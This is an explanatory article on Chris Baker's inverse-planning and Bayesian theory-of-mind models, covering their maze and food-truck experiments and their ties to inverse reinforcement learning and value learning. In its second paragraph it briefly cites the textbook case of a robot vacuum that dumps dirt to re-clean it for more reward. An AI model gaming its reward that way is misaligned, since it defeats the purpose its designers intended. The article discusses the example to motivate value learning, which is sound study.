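# Chris L. Baker's inverse-planning model of theory of mind and its part in value learning

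## The idea of planning in reverse, 1998 to 2007

As a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the cognitive scientist Chris L. Baker worked with Josh Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe on a mathematical model of how people infer one another's goals from behaviour. In this model, an observer assumes that another person plans more or less rationally, and reasons backwards from what the person does to what they want. This kind of reasoning is of practical interest in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that an autonomous system must align its values with those of the people around it if it is to help them without unwarranted risk. To do so, it has to learn those values, and people's behaviour is an obvious source of evidence about them.

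It is easy to make mistakes when writing down a system's values by hand. In a well-known textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In value learning, the system instead learns what people value from evidence such as their choices. To do this, it needs an account of how wants lead to actions, including mistaken ones. Baker's model contains such an account, but it is the one that human observers seem to use, and observers can be wrong about each other. So even if the model describes observers well, it is an open question how far it can be used to find out what people want.

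### Baker's career and aims

Baker received a bachelor's degree from the University of Washington in 2004. In the doctoral thesis *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker (2012) recalls first encountering machine learning and social robotics in Rajesh Rao's laboratory there, alongside two PhD students studying how machines could learn by imitation. Baker then went to MIT to build computational models of theory of mind with Tenenbaum, "a somewhat risky proposition" because the direction was new for the laboratory and the field. During Baker's first semester, Tenenbaum set up a "Computational Mindreading Group" with Saxe, who brought the expertise on theory of mind. Tenenbaum supervised the thesis, which Baker submitted in 2012.

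In 2017 Baker, Yibiao Zhao and Debbie Yu founded ISEE, a company that makes self-driving systems for trucks in freight yards. Zhao had been Baker's lab partner at MIT, according to *This Startup Wants to Bring ‘Common Sense’ to Self-Driving Cars* (Reints, 2018). De Wolff's *Common sense artificial intelligence*, a profile for MIT's Startup Exchange, lists Baker as chief scientist and quotes Zhao on the purpose of the psychology: "human drivers and pedestrians are more than obstacles". Baker was still at the company in 2024, when *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) proposed a way of training controllers that penalises them only for safety violations they cause, judged against what a safe default policy would have done. The paper deals with safety in the engineering sense, and no public statement by Baker on AI risk, alignment or governance has come to light.

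Baker's stated aims for machines are about competence. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, a research abstract for MIT's computer science laboratory, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2007) observed that computers have great difficulty inferring goals and hoped that models of human inference would "close the gap between human and computer performance". Ten years later, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) suggested that such work could help engineers build machines that interact with people "in more fluent, human-like ways".

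### Two lines of ancestry

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states. Psychologists took the term from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on chimpanzees. Baker later gave mathematical form to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent that does what will best achieve its desires given its beliefs. Baker and colleagues call the expectation that agents will act this way the principle of rationality. Baker states that the principle describes what observers expect and does not require people to plan or act rationally in all circumstances. Observers look for the mental states that make an action seem sensible, which Baker calls "explanation by rationalization".

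Infants seem to reason this way before they can talk. The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra showed one-year-olds a circle that travelled in an arc over an obstacle to reach another object. After the obstacle was removed, the infants looked longer, a usual sign of surprise, when the circle kept to its old arc than when it took a straight line. Infants who had first seen the arc with no obstacle under it looked equally at both paths. In a later study by Gergely and colleagues, an adult switched on a light-box with her forehead. A week later, most infants who had seen her do this with her hands free copied the method, but few did if she had been holding a blanket around herself. The blanket explained why she used her forehead. Without such an explanation, an inefficient action suggests that the method is part of the goal.

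Gergely and Csibra described this reasoning almost as deduction. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, a paper for the 2005 NIPS conference on machine learning, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe argued that deduction was not enough, because too many goals fit any stretch of behaviour. Observers need degrees of confidence in each goal, which should depend on how plausible the goal was beforehand and how well it accounts for what the agent did.

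Machine learning researchers had reached the same problem earlier, starting from a different question. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns how to act to collect reward. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the reverse problem of inferring an agent's reward function from how it acts, now known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). According to a summary on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, Russell's reasons for wanting a solution include that the reward functions of people and animals can't be observed directly, and that a machine learning a task by watching a demonstrator may benefit from learning the demonstrator's reward function first.

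Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal, and derived three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. The set is usually large, and it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Assuming that an agent behaves optimally is therefore not enough to identify what it wants.

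IRL thus predates Baker's first paper on the subject by seven years. The 2005 paper cites Ng and Russell, places IRL among the methods closest to the way people reason, and describes its own framework as "similar in spirit to IRL". The difference, according to Baker and colleagues, is that the goals people attribute to each other are much more structured than a conventional IRL reward function. Such a goal might be to reach a particular object, take a particular route, or do one thing before another. Their aim was also different, because IRL researchers try to recover the agent's true reward, while Baker and colleagues wanted their model to give the same answer as a human observer, whether or not that answer was right.

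### The model, step by step

Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals, and sometimes its beliefs, by running a model of its planning backwards with Bayes' rule, the probability rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, proposed that observers think of other agents as planners solving a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, the effects of those actions, and rewards or costs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, illustrate this with golf. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, the effect is uncertain, and every stroke costs 1.

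In the simpler mazes of Baker's experiments, the state is the agent's square, together with the walls and the possible goals. The agent can stay put or step to any of the eight neighbouring squares that no wall blocks. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step √2, in proportion to distance. Staying put also costs 1, which discourages waiting. Costs stop once the agent reaches its goal, so a rational agent takes the shortest way there. The agent knows the current state, so it is never mistaken about where the walls and goals are.

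Next, the model works out for each candidate goal g what every square s is worth. The value V of a square is minus the total cost the agent should expect to pay from there to the goal. The value Q of taking action a is the value of the square s′ where the action leads, less the cost C of the action itself:

Q(s, a) = V(s′) − C(a)

Where the outcome of an action is uncertain, V(s′) becomes an average over the possible outcomes.

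A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest Q. Real agents dither and slip, and an observer who allowed for no slips would have to rule out a goal for good after one odd step. Baker therefore used softmax choice, also called Boltzmann or noisily rational choice:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random. At β = 1, given two actions whose values differ by one unit, it takes the better one 73 per cent of the time. As β grows, its behaviour approaches that of a perfect planner. Only differences in value affect the choice. The meaning of β depends on the units of cost, so if every cost doubles, halving β gives the same behaviour. In the 2005 version, V also accounts for the agent's future mistakes, because the expected cost from each square assumes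 that the agent will keep choosing by the same noisy rule.

The last step is the inversion. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive steps gives the probability of the whole path under each goal, and Bayes' rule turns that round:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent has moved. The observer computes the product on the right for every candidate goal and scales the results to add up to 1. The observer then predicts what the agent will do next, or in a different maze, by averaging the forward model's predictions over the goals, weighting each goal by its new probability.

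If an observer had only learned which moves go with which goal in one maze, it could not reliably infer goals after a wall moved. Baker and colleagues made this objection to earlier probabilistic models, including a model of imitation by Rao, Shon and Meltzoff, from the circle in which Baker had started out. Inverse planning handles the change by working out new plans for each goal. However, somebody must supply the list of possible goals, and if the true goal is missing, Bayes' rule still assigns all the probability to the wrong ones.

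### A wall with a gap

Suppose an agent stands before a wall with a gap in it and could be heading for goal A or goal B. Going through the gap costs 10 for either goal, while going around the wall costs 10 for A and 12 for B. The agent goes around. Softmax properly applies to each step, but treating the route as one choice keeps the arithmetic short.

An agent that wants A is indifferent between the routes and goes around half the time. An agent that wants B goes around with probability exp(−12β) / (exp(−10β) + exp(−12β)), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(2β)). At β = 1 that is about 0.12. With equal priors, the probability that an agent that goes around wants A is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.12), or about 0.81. The table gives this probability for other values of β, and for an agent that goes through the gap.

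| β | P(around, if goal is A) | P(around, if goal is B) | P(A) after going around | P(A) after using the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

The path around the wall is evidence for A only because the agent passed up the gap, a shortcut that someone who wanted B would probably have used. An observer who could not see the gap would learn nothing about the goal from the same path. The inference is weaker in the other direction. An agent bound for B would use the gap, but so would half of those bound for A, so the probability of B never rises above two thirds, however high β is.

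The strength of the conclusion depends on β, which the observer cannot determine from the agent's steps. An observer who assumes the agent plans carefully will be nearly certain of the goal, but only weakly confident if the agent might be a careless planner. The prior matters as much. If B had been four times as likely as A at the outset, the same detour at β = 1 would make the two goals about equally likely.

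### The papers of 2005 and 2007

The 2005 paper provided this method and a first proposal for which goals the model should consider. A simple goal is an end point. A complex goal adds a via-point, a place the agent wants to pass through on the way. Baker and colleagues set the prior to favour simple goals, and because a maze has far more combinations of end point and via-point than end points alone, each complex goal has a very low initial probability. They tested the model on versions of Gergely and Csibra's scenes. After an arc over an obstacle, the model rated the straight path as much more probable than the curved one. After an arc over nothing, it inferred a via-point and gave the two paths about equal probability, similar to the infants' responses.

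In another experiment, sixteen adults watched a cartoon mouse run to a piece of cheese from four starting places. In one condition the mouse always ran more or less directly. In the other it ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box and then to the cheese. The first run was identical in both conditions, and after it everyone expected a direct route next time. Those who then saw the detours grew more confident with each run that the mouse would go by way of the spot. The model reproduced this gradual shift, but the result supports it only mildly, because the comparison rests on eight average ratings and a fitted curve converted the model's output to the seven-point rating scale.

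The first proper quantitative tests came in 2007. Baker and colleagues credited Verma and Baker's former adviser, Rao, with a similar framework. They compared three assumptions an observer might make about an agent who takes an indirect path: the agent may be pursuing one goal noisily, it may have a subgoal on the way, or it may have changed its mind. Sixteen people watched cartoon aliens move through mazes with three marked goals, and after each of 100 partial paths they rated how likely each goal was. The best version of the single-goal model correlated with the average ratings at 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The model with subgoals reached 0.94, and the model with changing goals reached 0.98.

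A further experiment distinguished between the two leading models. Sixteen other people saw complete paths and then judged which goal the alien had had in mind at some earlier point. If observers assume that an agent keeps one final goal throughout, a clear ending should change their judgements about the beginning, but it mostly did not. People's judgements in hindsight had a correlation of 0.89 with those the first group had made as the paths unfolded, and they were willing to say that the alien had wanted one thing and then another. The changing-goals model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hindsight judgements, compared with 0.78 for the subgoal model and 0.60 for the single-goal model.

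The ratings are good evidence that people quickly drop an old interpretation when an agent turns, but much weaker evidence that they weigh the agent's whole path, as Bayes' rule requires when goals persist. With three goals, a switching probability of two thirds means that the alien draws a new goal at random at every step, so its earlier moves give no information about its present goal. This version of the model, which has no memory, still reached 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.92 in the second.

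## Testing the model on people's judgements, 2009 to 2017

The success of the memoryless model in 2007 left open whether observers weigh an agent's whole path or simply look at where it is heading now. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker and colleagues made that model an explicit rival to the others and added an experiment on predicting an agent's future paths. The three models from 2007 became M1, M2 and M3, and the memoryless version became H:

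- M1: the agent keeps one goal. A detour can only be noise, so M1 needs a low β to allow for one.
- M2: the agent may change its goal. The number γ (gamma) is the probability of a change after any step.
- M3: the agent may have a subgoal. The number κ (kappa) sets how likely that is beforehand.
- H, for "heuristic": only the latest move counts. Formally, H is M2 with γ set to 1.

### Three experiments in mazes

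Experiments 1 and 2 followed the 2007 designs. Sixteen people in Experiment 1 rated an alien's goal as its path unfolded, and sixteen others in Experiment 2 judged it in hindsight. Experiment 1 used 99 stimuli on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Goals A and B were in the two right-hand corners, and goal C was in one of four other places. A wall rose from the bottom edge, either solid or with a gap.

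The best-fitting correlations in Experiment 1 match the earlier ones to two decimal places, so both analyses probably used the same ratings. For the new, stricter analysis, Baker and colleagues used bootstrap cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model's parameters to some of the trials and tests the model on the others. This keeps a model from scoring better merely because it has more parameters to adjust. The table gives the resulting correlations with people's average ratings.

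| Experiment | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the agent's present goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2: its goal at an earlier moment | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3: the path it will take next | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

As in 2007, the models with a single lasting final goal, M1 and M3, do worst on judgements in hindsight.

In Experiment 1, H predicted people's judgements almost as well as M2, which suggests that people might not need the earlier part of the path to infer the goal. Baker and colleagues pointed out that in most trials the agent follows one shortest path to one goal, so all four models give similar answers. They therefore looked separately at the tenth and eleventh steps of trials with a gap in the wall. By the tenth step, an agent that had gone around the wall was making moves that suited A and B equally well, so H rated the two goals about equally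 likely. But people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as expected if they remembered that an agent heading for B would have used the gap.

At the eleventh step, some of these agents turned clearly towards B, and people immediately switched their judgements to B. M1 still favoured A, and M3 shifted only weakly. Only M2 matched people both when they relied on the earlier path and when they overruled it. All of H's large errors came from these trials. They are a small share of the experiment, but the models disagree only in these trials, which are good evidence that people remember the gap.

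H is less of an alternative to planning than its name suggests, because it still uses the planning model to infer which goal the latest step serves, given the walls. Its high score therefore shows that most trials required little memory, and is not evidence against planning. Only later experiments properly tested the planning model against simple visual cues.

### Predicting the next path

Experiment 3 tested how people predict an agent's future actions. Twenty-three participants watched an alien reach a single marked goal, up to four times from different starting places. After each run, they rated which of two paths it was more likely to take from a new starting place. One path led straight to the goal, and the other passed through a possible subgoal.

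People inferred a subgoal when the alien's path bent in open space, but not when a wall explained a similar bend. They became surer with each run that passed through the same spot, and longer detours persuaded them more than short ones. M3 reproduced these patterns because a large detour is very improbable for an agent with only one goal, and chance is even less likely to explain the same detour from several starting places. M1 always predicted the direct route. Baker and colleagues had to extend M2 and H before these models could make predictions here. Both treated each detour as a change of mind, so they predicted more arbitrary changes.

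No single model matched people's judgements best in all three experiments. M2 did best when people judged a path as it unfolded or in hindsight, and M3 did best when they predicted a new one. Baker and colleagues suggested that observers choose the kind of goal that best explains all the behaviour they have seen in a given setting. To support this, they calculated how probable each model made the paths, without using people's ratings. In every experiment, the model that best explained the paths also best matched people's judgements. This account is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

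Marcus and Davis (2013) argued in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* that the view of the mind as a near-optimal engine of probabilistic inference is less promising than many believe, and that post hoc practices undermine it. Their objection applies to Baker's model to the extent that the modeller chooses the list of goals and adjusts β after collecting the ratings. Comparisons among models are less vulnerable to this objection than any single high correlation, because every model had the same chance to fit.

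### Adding beliefs

The agents in these mazes always knew where everything was, but people often don't, and may, for example, go to a shop that turns out to be closed. In a 2011 conference paper, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum extended inverse planning to such cases with a model called Bayesian theory of mind (BToM), which infers an agent's beliefs and desires together. Baker's 2012 doctoral thesis includes this work, and the fullest tests appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2017.

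BToM replaces the MDP with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state and acts on beliefs about it. A belief here is a set of probabilities, one for each way the world might be. For a single step, Baker and colleagues write the inference in a form equivalent to this:

P(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ P(o | s) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₀, d, s)

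The observer sees the action a. The unknowns are the agent's belief before looking, b₀, what it sees, o, its belief afterwards, b₁, its desires, d, and possibly parts of the situation, s. The last term is the prior. The three before it describe how the agent works:

- P(o | s) covers perception. The agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, in any direction, unless a building is in the way. The 2011 version also allowed a small chance that it fails to notice something.
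- P(b₁ | o, b₀) covers the updating of beliefs. The agent applies Bayes' rule to what it sees, so it gives up any possibility that the sight rules out.
- P(a | b₁, d) covers planning. The agent weighs the rewards it expects, given its beliefs, against the cost of each step, and picks an action by softmax choice.

BToM also represents desires in more detail. In the earlier mazes, the observer inferred which of a few goals the agent had. In BToM, the agent assigns a value to every option, which is closer to the reward functions of inverse reinforcement learning. In the 2011 version, each of three options could have one of seven values, from −20 to 100, and the program had to compute an approximate plan for each of the 343 combinations.

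### A truck that is not there

The main experiment was about a student looking for lunch on a campus. Three food trucks sometimes visit, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. From the office door, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck parked there, pauses, and goes back to the Korean one.

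Walking past the Korean truck takes extra steps, so the student must want one of the others more and must think there is a fair chance of finding it. The student then turns back on seeing the Lebanese truck, which shows that the student likes it less than the Korean one. That leaves the Mexican truck as the favourite and suggests that the student set out expecting to find it behind the building. The sixteen participants whose ratings Baker and colleagues analysed drew these conclusions, and BToM produced the same ones. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so a rule that identifies the goal as the object the agent is approaching could not have selected it.

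Both people and the model adjusted their inferences when the scene changed slightly. If the far spot is empty, the student's return to the Korean truck no longer shows which of the two missing trucks was the favourite. If the student goes straight to the Korean truck without looking behind the building, that truck is probably the favourite, but the path shows little about how the student ranked the other two or what the student thought was in the far spot.

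### The wall and the gap again

Uncertainty about beliefs can greatly weaken an inference about goals. In the earlier example of a wall with a gap, the agent's detour at β = 1 raised the probability of goal A to 0.81, on the assumption that the agent knew of the gap. Suppose now that the agent is as likely as not to believe the gap closed, whichever goal it has. An agent with that belief always goes around, so:

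P(around | A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.75

P(around | B) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56

With equal priors, the probability of A is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.56), or about 0.57. The detour is now much weaker evidence for A, because an agent that wanted B might have taken it by mistake. Instead, it is evidence about the agent's belief, and it raises the probability that the agent thought the gap was closed from 0.50 to 0.76. Learning that the goal was B would raise that probability further, to 0.89.

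When the agent certainly knew of the gap, the probability of A approached 1 as β grew and the agent planned more carefully. Now that the agent may not have known of it, the probability never rises above 0.60, however well the agent plans.

### How well BToM matched people

In the 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues compared BToM with three simpler models. TrueBelief assumes the agent knows where every truck is. NoCost assumes walking is free, so the agent has no reason to take a short route. MotionHeuristic has no model of a mind and predicts ratings from whether the agent moved towards each possible goal or towards an alternative, with weights fitted to the participants' answers. The first two columns of figures come from 73 food-truck scenes, and the last comes from a second experiment on inferring where unseen food carts are.

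| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief had little chance of doing well on beliefs because it does not allow for false ones. Its lower score on desires is more informative, because it shows that a model that ignores what the agent believed also makes worse inferences about what the agent wanted.

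MotionHeuristic matched BToM on beliefs, which is the most awkward result for Baker and his coauthors. They replied that the heuristic's predictions were poorly calibrated, since these fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation inside either, and covered a narrower range than people's ratings. That criticism is fair, but the belief ratings in this experiment are still weak evidence that people reason about the agent's mind.

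The correlation of 0.91 for desires is also weaker evidence for the model than the number of scenes suggests. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back, and people's ratings of desire barely changed within a type. When Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the correlation between BToM's predictions and people's ratings fell to 0.07 for desires and 0.28 for beliefs. People's ratings of belief did depend on details such as the layout of the buildings, and the model captured part of that variation.

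### Inferring what only the agent can see

The second experiment in the 2017 paper separated the models more clearly. Afghani, Burmese and Colombian food carts stood in halls to the north, west and east, but participants could not see which cart was where. They knew that the agent liked Afghani food best and Colombian least, that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed, and that the agent would search until it found the best open cart. They saw only the agent's path and rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements of carts was.

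In one scene the agent looks into the north hall, walks to the west hall, and then returns to the north to eat. The north cart must therefore be open, but the agent first went looking for something better. If the Colombian cart had been in the west, the agent would have gone on to the east to look for the Afghani cart. It did not, so the Afghani cart must have been in the west and closed. The Burmese cart is then in the north and the Colombian in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and BToM produced the same answer.

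Baker and colleagues recruited participants online and analysed the responses of 176, who each made 114 ratings across 19 scenes. MotionHeuristic reached only 0.61, despite having 48 fitted weights. The result is the best evidence in these papers that people reason about what an agent has seen. The experiment did not test whether people can infer what the agent wants, because participants knew the agent's preferences in advance.

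In his thesis, Baker challenges simple cues in a different way, using an experiment with two moving dots. Twenty people judged whether each dot was approaching or avoiding the other. When the dots moved towards each other, a rule based only on the distance between them always classified this as "approaching". As the planning model predicted, people were unsure of a dot's intentions when gaps in the walls meant that the same move made sense for both fleeing and chasing.

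### Objections and replies

All these experiments used schematic figures on small grids. In 2009 Baker and colleagues argued that such tasks share much with more natural ones, and that MDPs can represent much richer settings, but conceded that it was not yet clear whether their findings would hold outside the laboratory. The samples were also small, with 16 to 23 people from MIT's subject pool in each experiment before the online one. All the participants were adults, although the work drew on abilities found in young children. Richardson, Baker and colleagues addressed children's inferences separately in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*.

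A more important limitation for value learning is that the experimenters drew the paths themselves, so there were no real desires against which to check observers' judgements. A high correlation therefore shows only that the model's inferences resemble people's.

Baker and colleagues also chose β to fit the ratings. In 2009 the best value was 2 for M2 in Experiment 1, 0.5 for M2 in Experiment 2 and 5 for M3 in Experiment 3. With these settings, an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by one unit would take the better one 88, 62 and 99 per cent of the time respectively. Baker and colleagues attributed the low β in Experiment 2 partly to their instructions, which said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, and partly to the harder task. A fairly wide range of values around the best one gave similar correlations, so the results depend less on the exact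 value. But β still describes how reliably observers expected the aliens to choose, not how reliably people choose.

The 2017 analysis left out five of its 78 scenes because Baker and colleagues judged them inconsistent with rational agency. In these scenes, the student took a long route to check the far spot when a shorter one was always available, so no belief or desire could make the route sensible. The 2011 paper appears to report the same experiment, but its analysis included such scenes and left out those that stopped partway, because many participants had found them confusing. The correlations were nearly the same, at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, so leaving out the irrational scenes did not produce the good fit. But Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum noted that these scenes accounted for most of the largest errors. Later models of biased agents try to handle this kind of behaviour,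 which looks like a plain mistake.

Finding the best plan in a POMDP is also intractable in general, and BToM makes this harder because it needs a plan for every combination of desires it considers. Baker and colleagues answered that approximate methods were good enough for their scenes and that some could handle problems with millions of states. They added that BToM is a theory of what people compute, and that the brain may well reach similar answers with less computation. For example, it might infer the agent's desires first and then use them to infer the agent's beliefs.

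### Explanation by rationalization

People might make the same judgements without any theory that others are rational. They could imagine what they would do in the agent's place, or rely on patterns learned from watching others. In the thesis, Baker accepts that the experiments cannot tell these possibilities apart, because in simple navigation people may both plan well and expect others to. Separating them requires settings where people's behaviour differs from what observers predict. Baker cites cases Saxe had collected in which observers expected people to act more rationally than they did, an error that observers simulating their own decisions should not make.

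Baker's model requires only that observers expect people to act rationally, not that people do so. Baker writes that the thesis gives evidence about what observers expect, but that how well people actually plan still needs testing. When people do plan well, as they may when walking to food, an observer's inferences should usually be true. When they don't, "explanation by rationalization" can mislead observers, because it supplies a sensible reason even for a mistake. If the hungry student had walked past the Korean truck out of habit, both an observer and BToM would probably still infer that the student hoped to find something better behind the building.

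## From reading goals to learning human values, 2009 to 2019

A value-learning system acts on what it infers about people's values, so if it mistakes a habit for a sensible plan, it could give people something they don't want. An observer who makes the same mistake in a psychology experiment does little harm.

Alignment researchers wanted such a method because people often misstate their aims. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A second, practical reason, which Steinhardt and Evans give in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), is that any record of human behaviour, from web logs to history books, is potential evidence about values, and nobody has to label it first. Copying the behaviour would often not be enough,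 because machines face different tasks from people and can take different actions.

### A helper's reward

*Help or Hinder* (2009), by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, connects Baker's work directly to a later alignment researcher, because Owain Evans was one of its authors. The paper is about how observers can tell that one agent is helping another. In Baker's mazes each agent had a goal of its own, but here a large agent's reward can depend on the reward of a small one:

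R(large) = ρ × E[R(small)] − c

E[R(small)] is the reward the large agent expects the small one to get, and c is the cost of the large agent's own move. ρ (rho) sets how much the large agent cares about the small one's reward. The large agent tries to help when ρ is positive and to hinder when it is negative. To choose a move, it needs a model of how the small agent plans. The observer works backwards through this process to infer what both agents want.

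Twenty adults watched 24 scenes, each stopped at four points, and judged whether the large agent wanted a flower, wanted a tree, or was trying to help or hinder the small agent. Ullman and colleagues compared inverse planning with a rival model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, weighted to fit people's answers. Overall, the two models did similarly well, with correlations with those answers of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model. But at telling helping from hindering, the correlation was 0.73 for inverse planning and only 0.44 for the cue model. An agent can help by pushing another towards its goal, moving a boulder or stepping aside, and these actions look quite different. When the cue weights were fitted to scenes where no boulder moved, the cue model's correlation was only 0.42 on scenes where one did.

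People sometimes inferred helping more readily than the model did. In one scene, the large agent pushes the small one a step towards the flower and then leaves. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but it was not strong evidence under the model, because the small agent was nearly at the flower and the large one could have avoided the effort of pushing.

The helper in this model already knows what the other agent wants, and only the observer has to infer it. In value learning, the machine has to infer what a person wants and also help them achieve it.

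### People who are wrong or tempted

Evans moved closer to value learning in work with Andreas Stuhlmüller, whom Baker thanks for feedback in his thesis, and Noah Goodman, one of Baker's regular co-authors. Their 2016 paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, starts from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and inverse planning, citing Baker's 2009 paper for the latter. They object that both methods usually treat departures from the best plan as random noise, although human mistakes are often systematic. For example, someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and a model that predicts the smoking well may still be wrong about what that person values.

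Their model allows for false beliefs, as Baker's Bayesian theory of mind does, and adds a bias called hyperbolic discounting. The agent multiplies a reward that is a delay d away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how impatient the agent is. Suppose k is 1 and d is in days. An agent offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow values the second offer at only $55 and takes the $100. If both offers are 30 days further off, they are worth $3.23 and $3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, it changes its mind.

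A naive agent does not foresee this change. Evans and colleagues give the example of Alice, who takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in. Beth has similar preferences but is a sophisticated agent, who correctly predicts her future choices, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In the model, the two agents differ only in how they imagine their later decisions. Alice assumes she will keep weighing rewards by their delay from today, while Beth knows she will measure the delays anew at each step.

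The program uses an agent's path to infer its preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise level together, along with whether it is naive, is sophisticated or does not discount. Alice's path means that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut shop. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

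In one case, an agent eats at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking a longer route to reach the cafe. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. Someone who expects to be tempted has a good reason to take the detour, but a model without discounting has to treat it as noise and infers a preference for donuts. The 0.59 figure depends partly on the prior, and is higher if the prior makes high noise less likely.

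Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgments in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the agent knew all the restaurants and had previously gone to the cafe. They rated explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model's three leading explanations matched theirs.

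The third experiment tested the two donut visits, and 54 per cent of 50 people inferred a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. If each person gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual 95 per cent margin would be closer to 14 points. The result suggests that many people don't simply count choices, but it only weakly supports the model's figure of 0.59. As in Baker's experiments, agreement with human judges cannot show that an inference is true, and Evans and colleagues called for other ways to evaluate such programs.

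### Influence in both directions

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resembles Baker's work but does not draw on it or cite him. Ziebart's method makes the probability of a whole route proportional to the exponential of its total reward, while Baker applied the same kind of rule to each step. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them begin with the same turn. A step-by-step rule gives those two routes a probability of 25 per cent each and the other route 50 per cent, whereas Ziebart's method gives all three the same probability.

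Ziebart and colleagues learned the preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of driving. Their predicted routes matched 79 per cent of the distance on new trips, compared with 77 per cent for a step-by-step rule and 72 per cent for predicting the fastest route. They also used Bayes' rule to infer a driver's destination from part of a trip, much as Baker inferred goals. The documented influence here runs from IRL to Baker, whose thesis names Ziebart and co-author Drew Bagnell among colleagues who had "a lasting influence on my work".

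Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not cite Baker either in their 2016 paper on cooperative IRL. They identify two flaws in the simple plan of having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and adopt it. First, a robot that adopted someone's desire for morning coffee would try to drink the coffee itself, when it should fetch it for the person. Second, standard IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot poorly, because it never learns where the spare supplies are.

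Cooperative IRL is a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. But a robot that expected this would then make 90 more staples, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. So the human does best by giving up a little immediate reward to inform the robot, which violates standard IRL's assumption that the human acts as if working alone.

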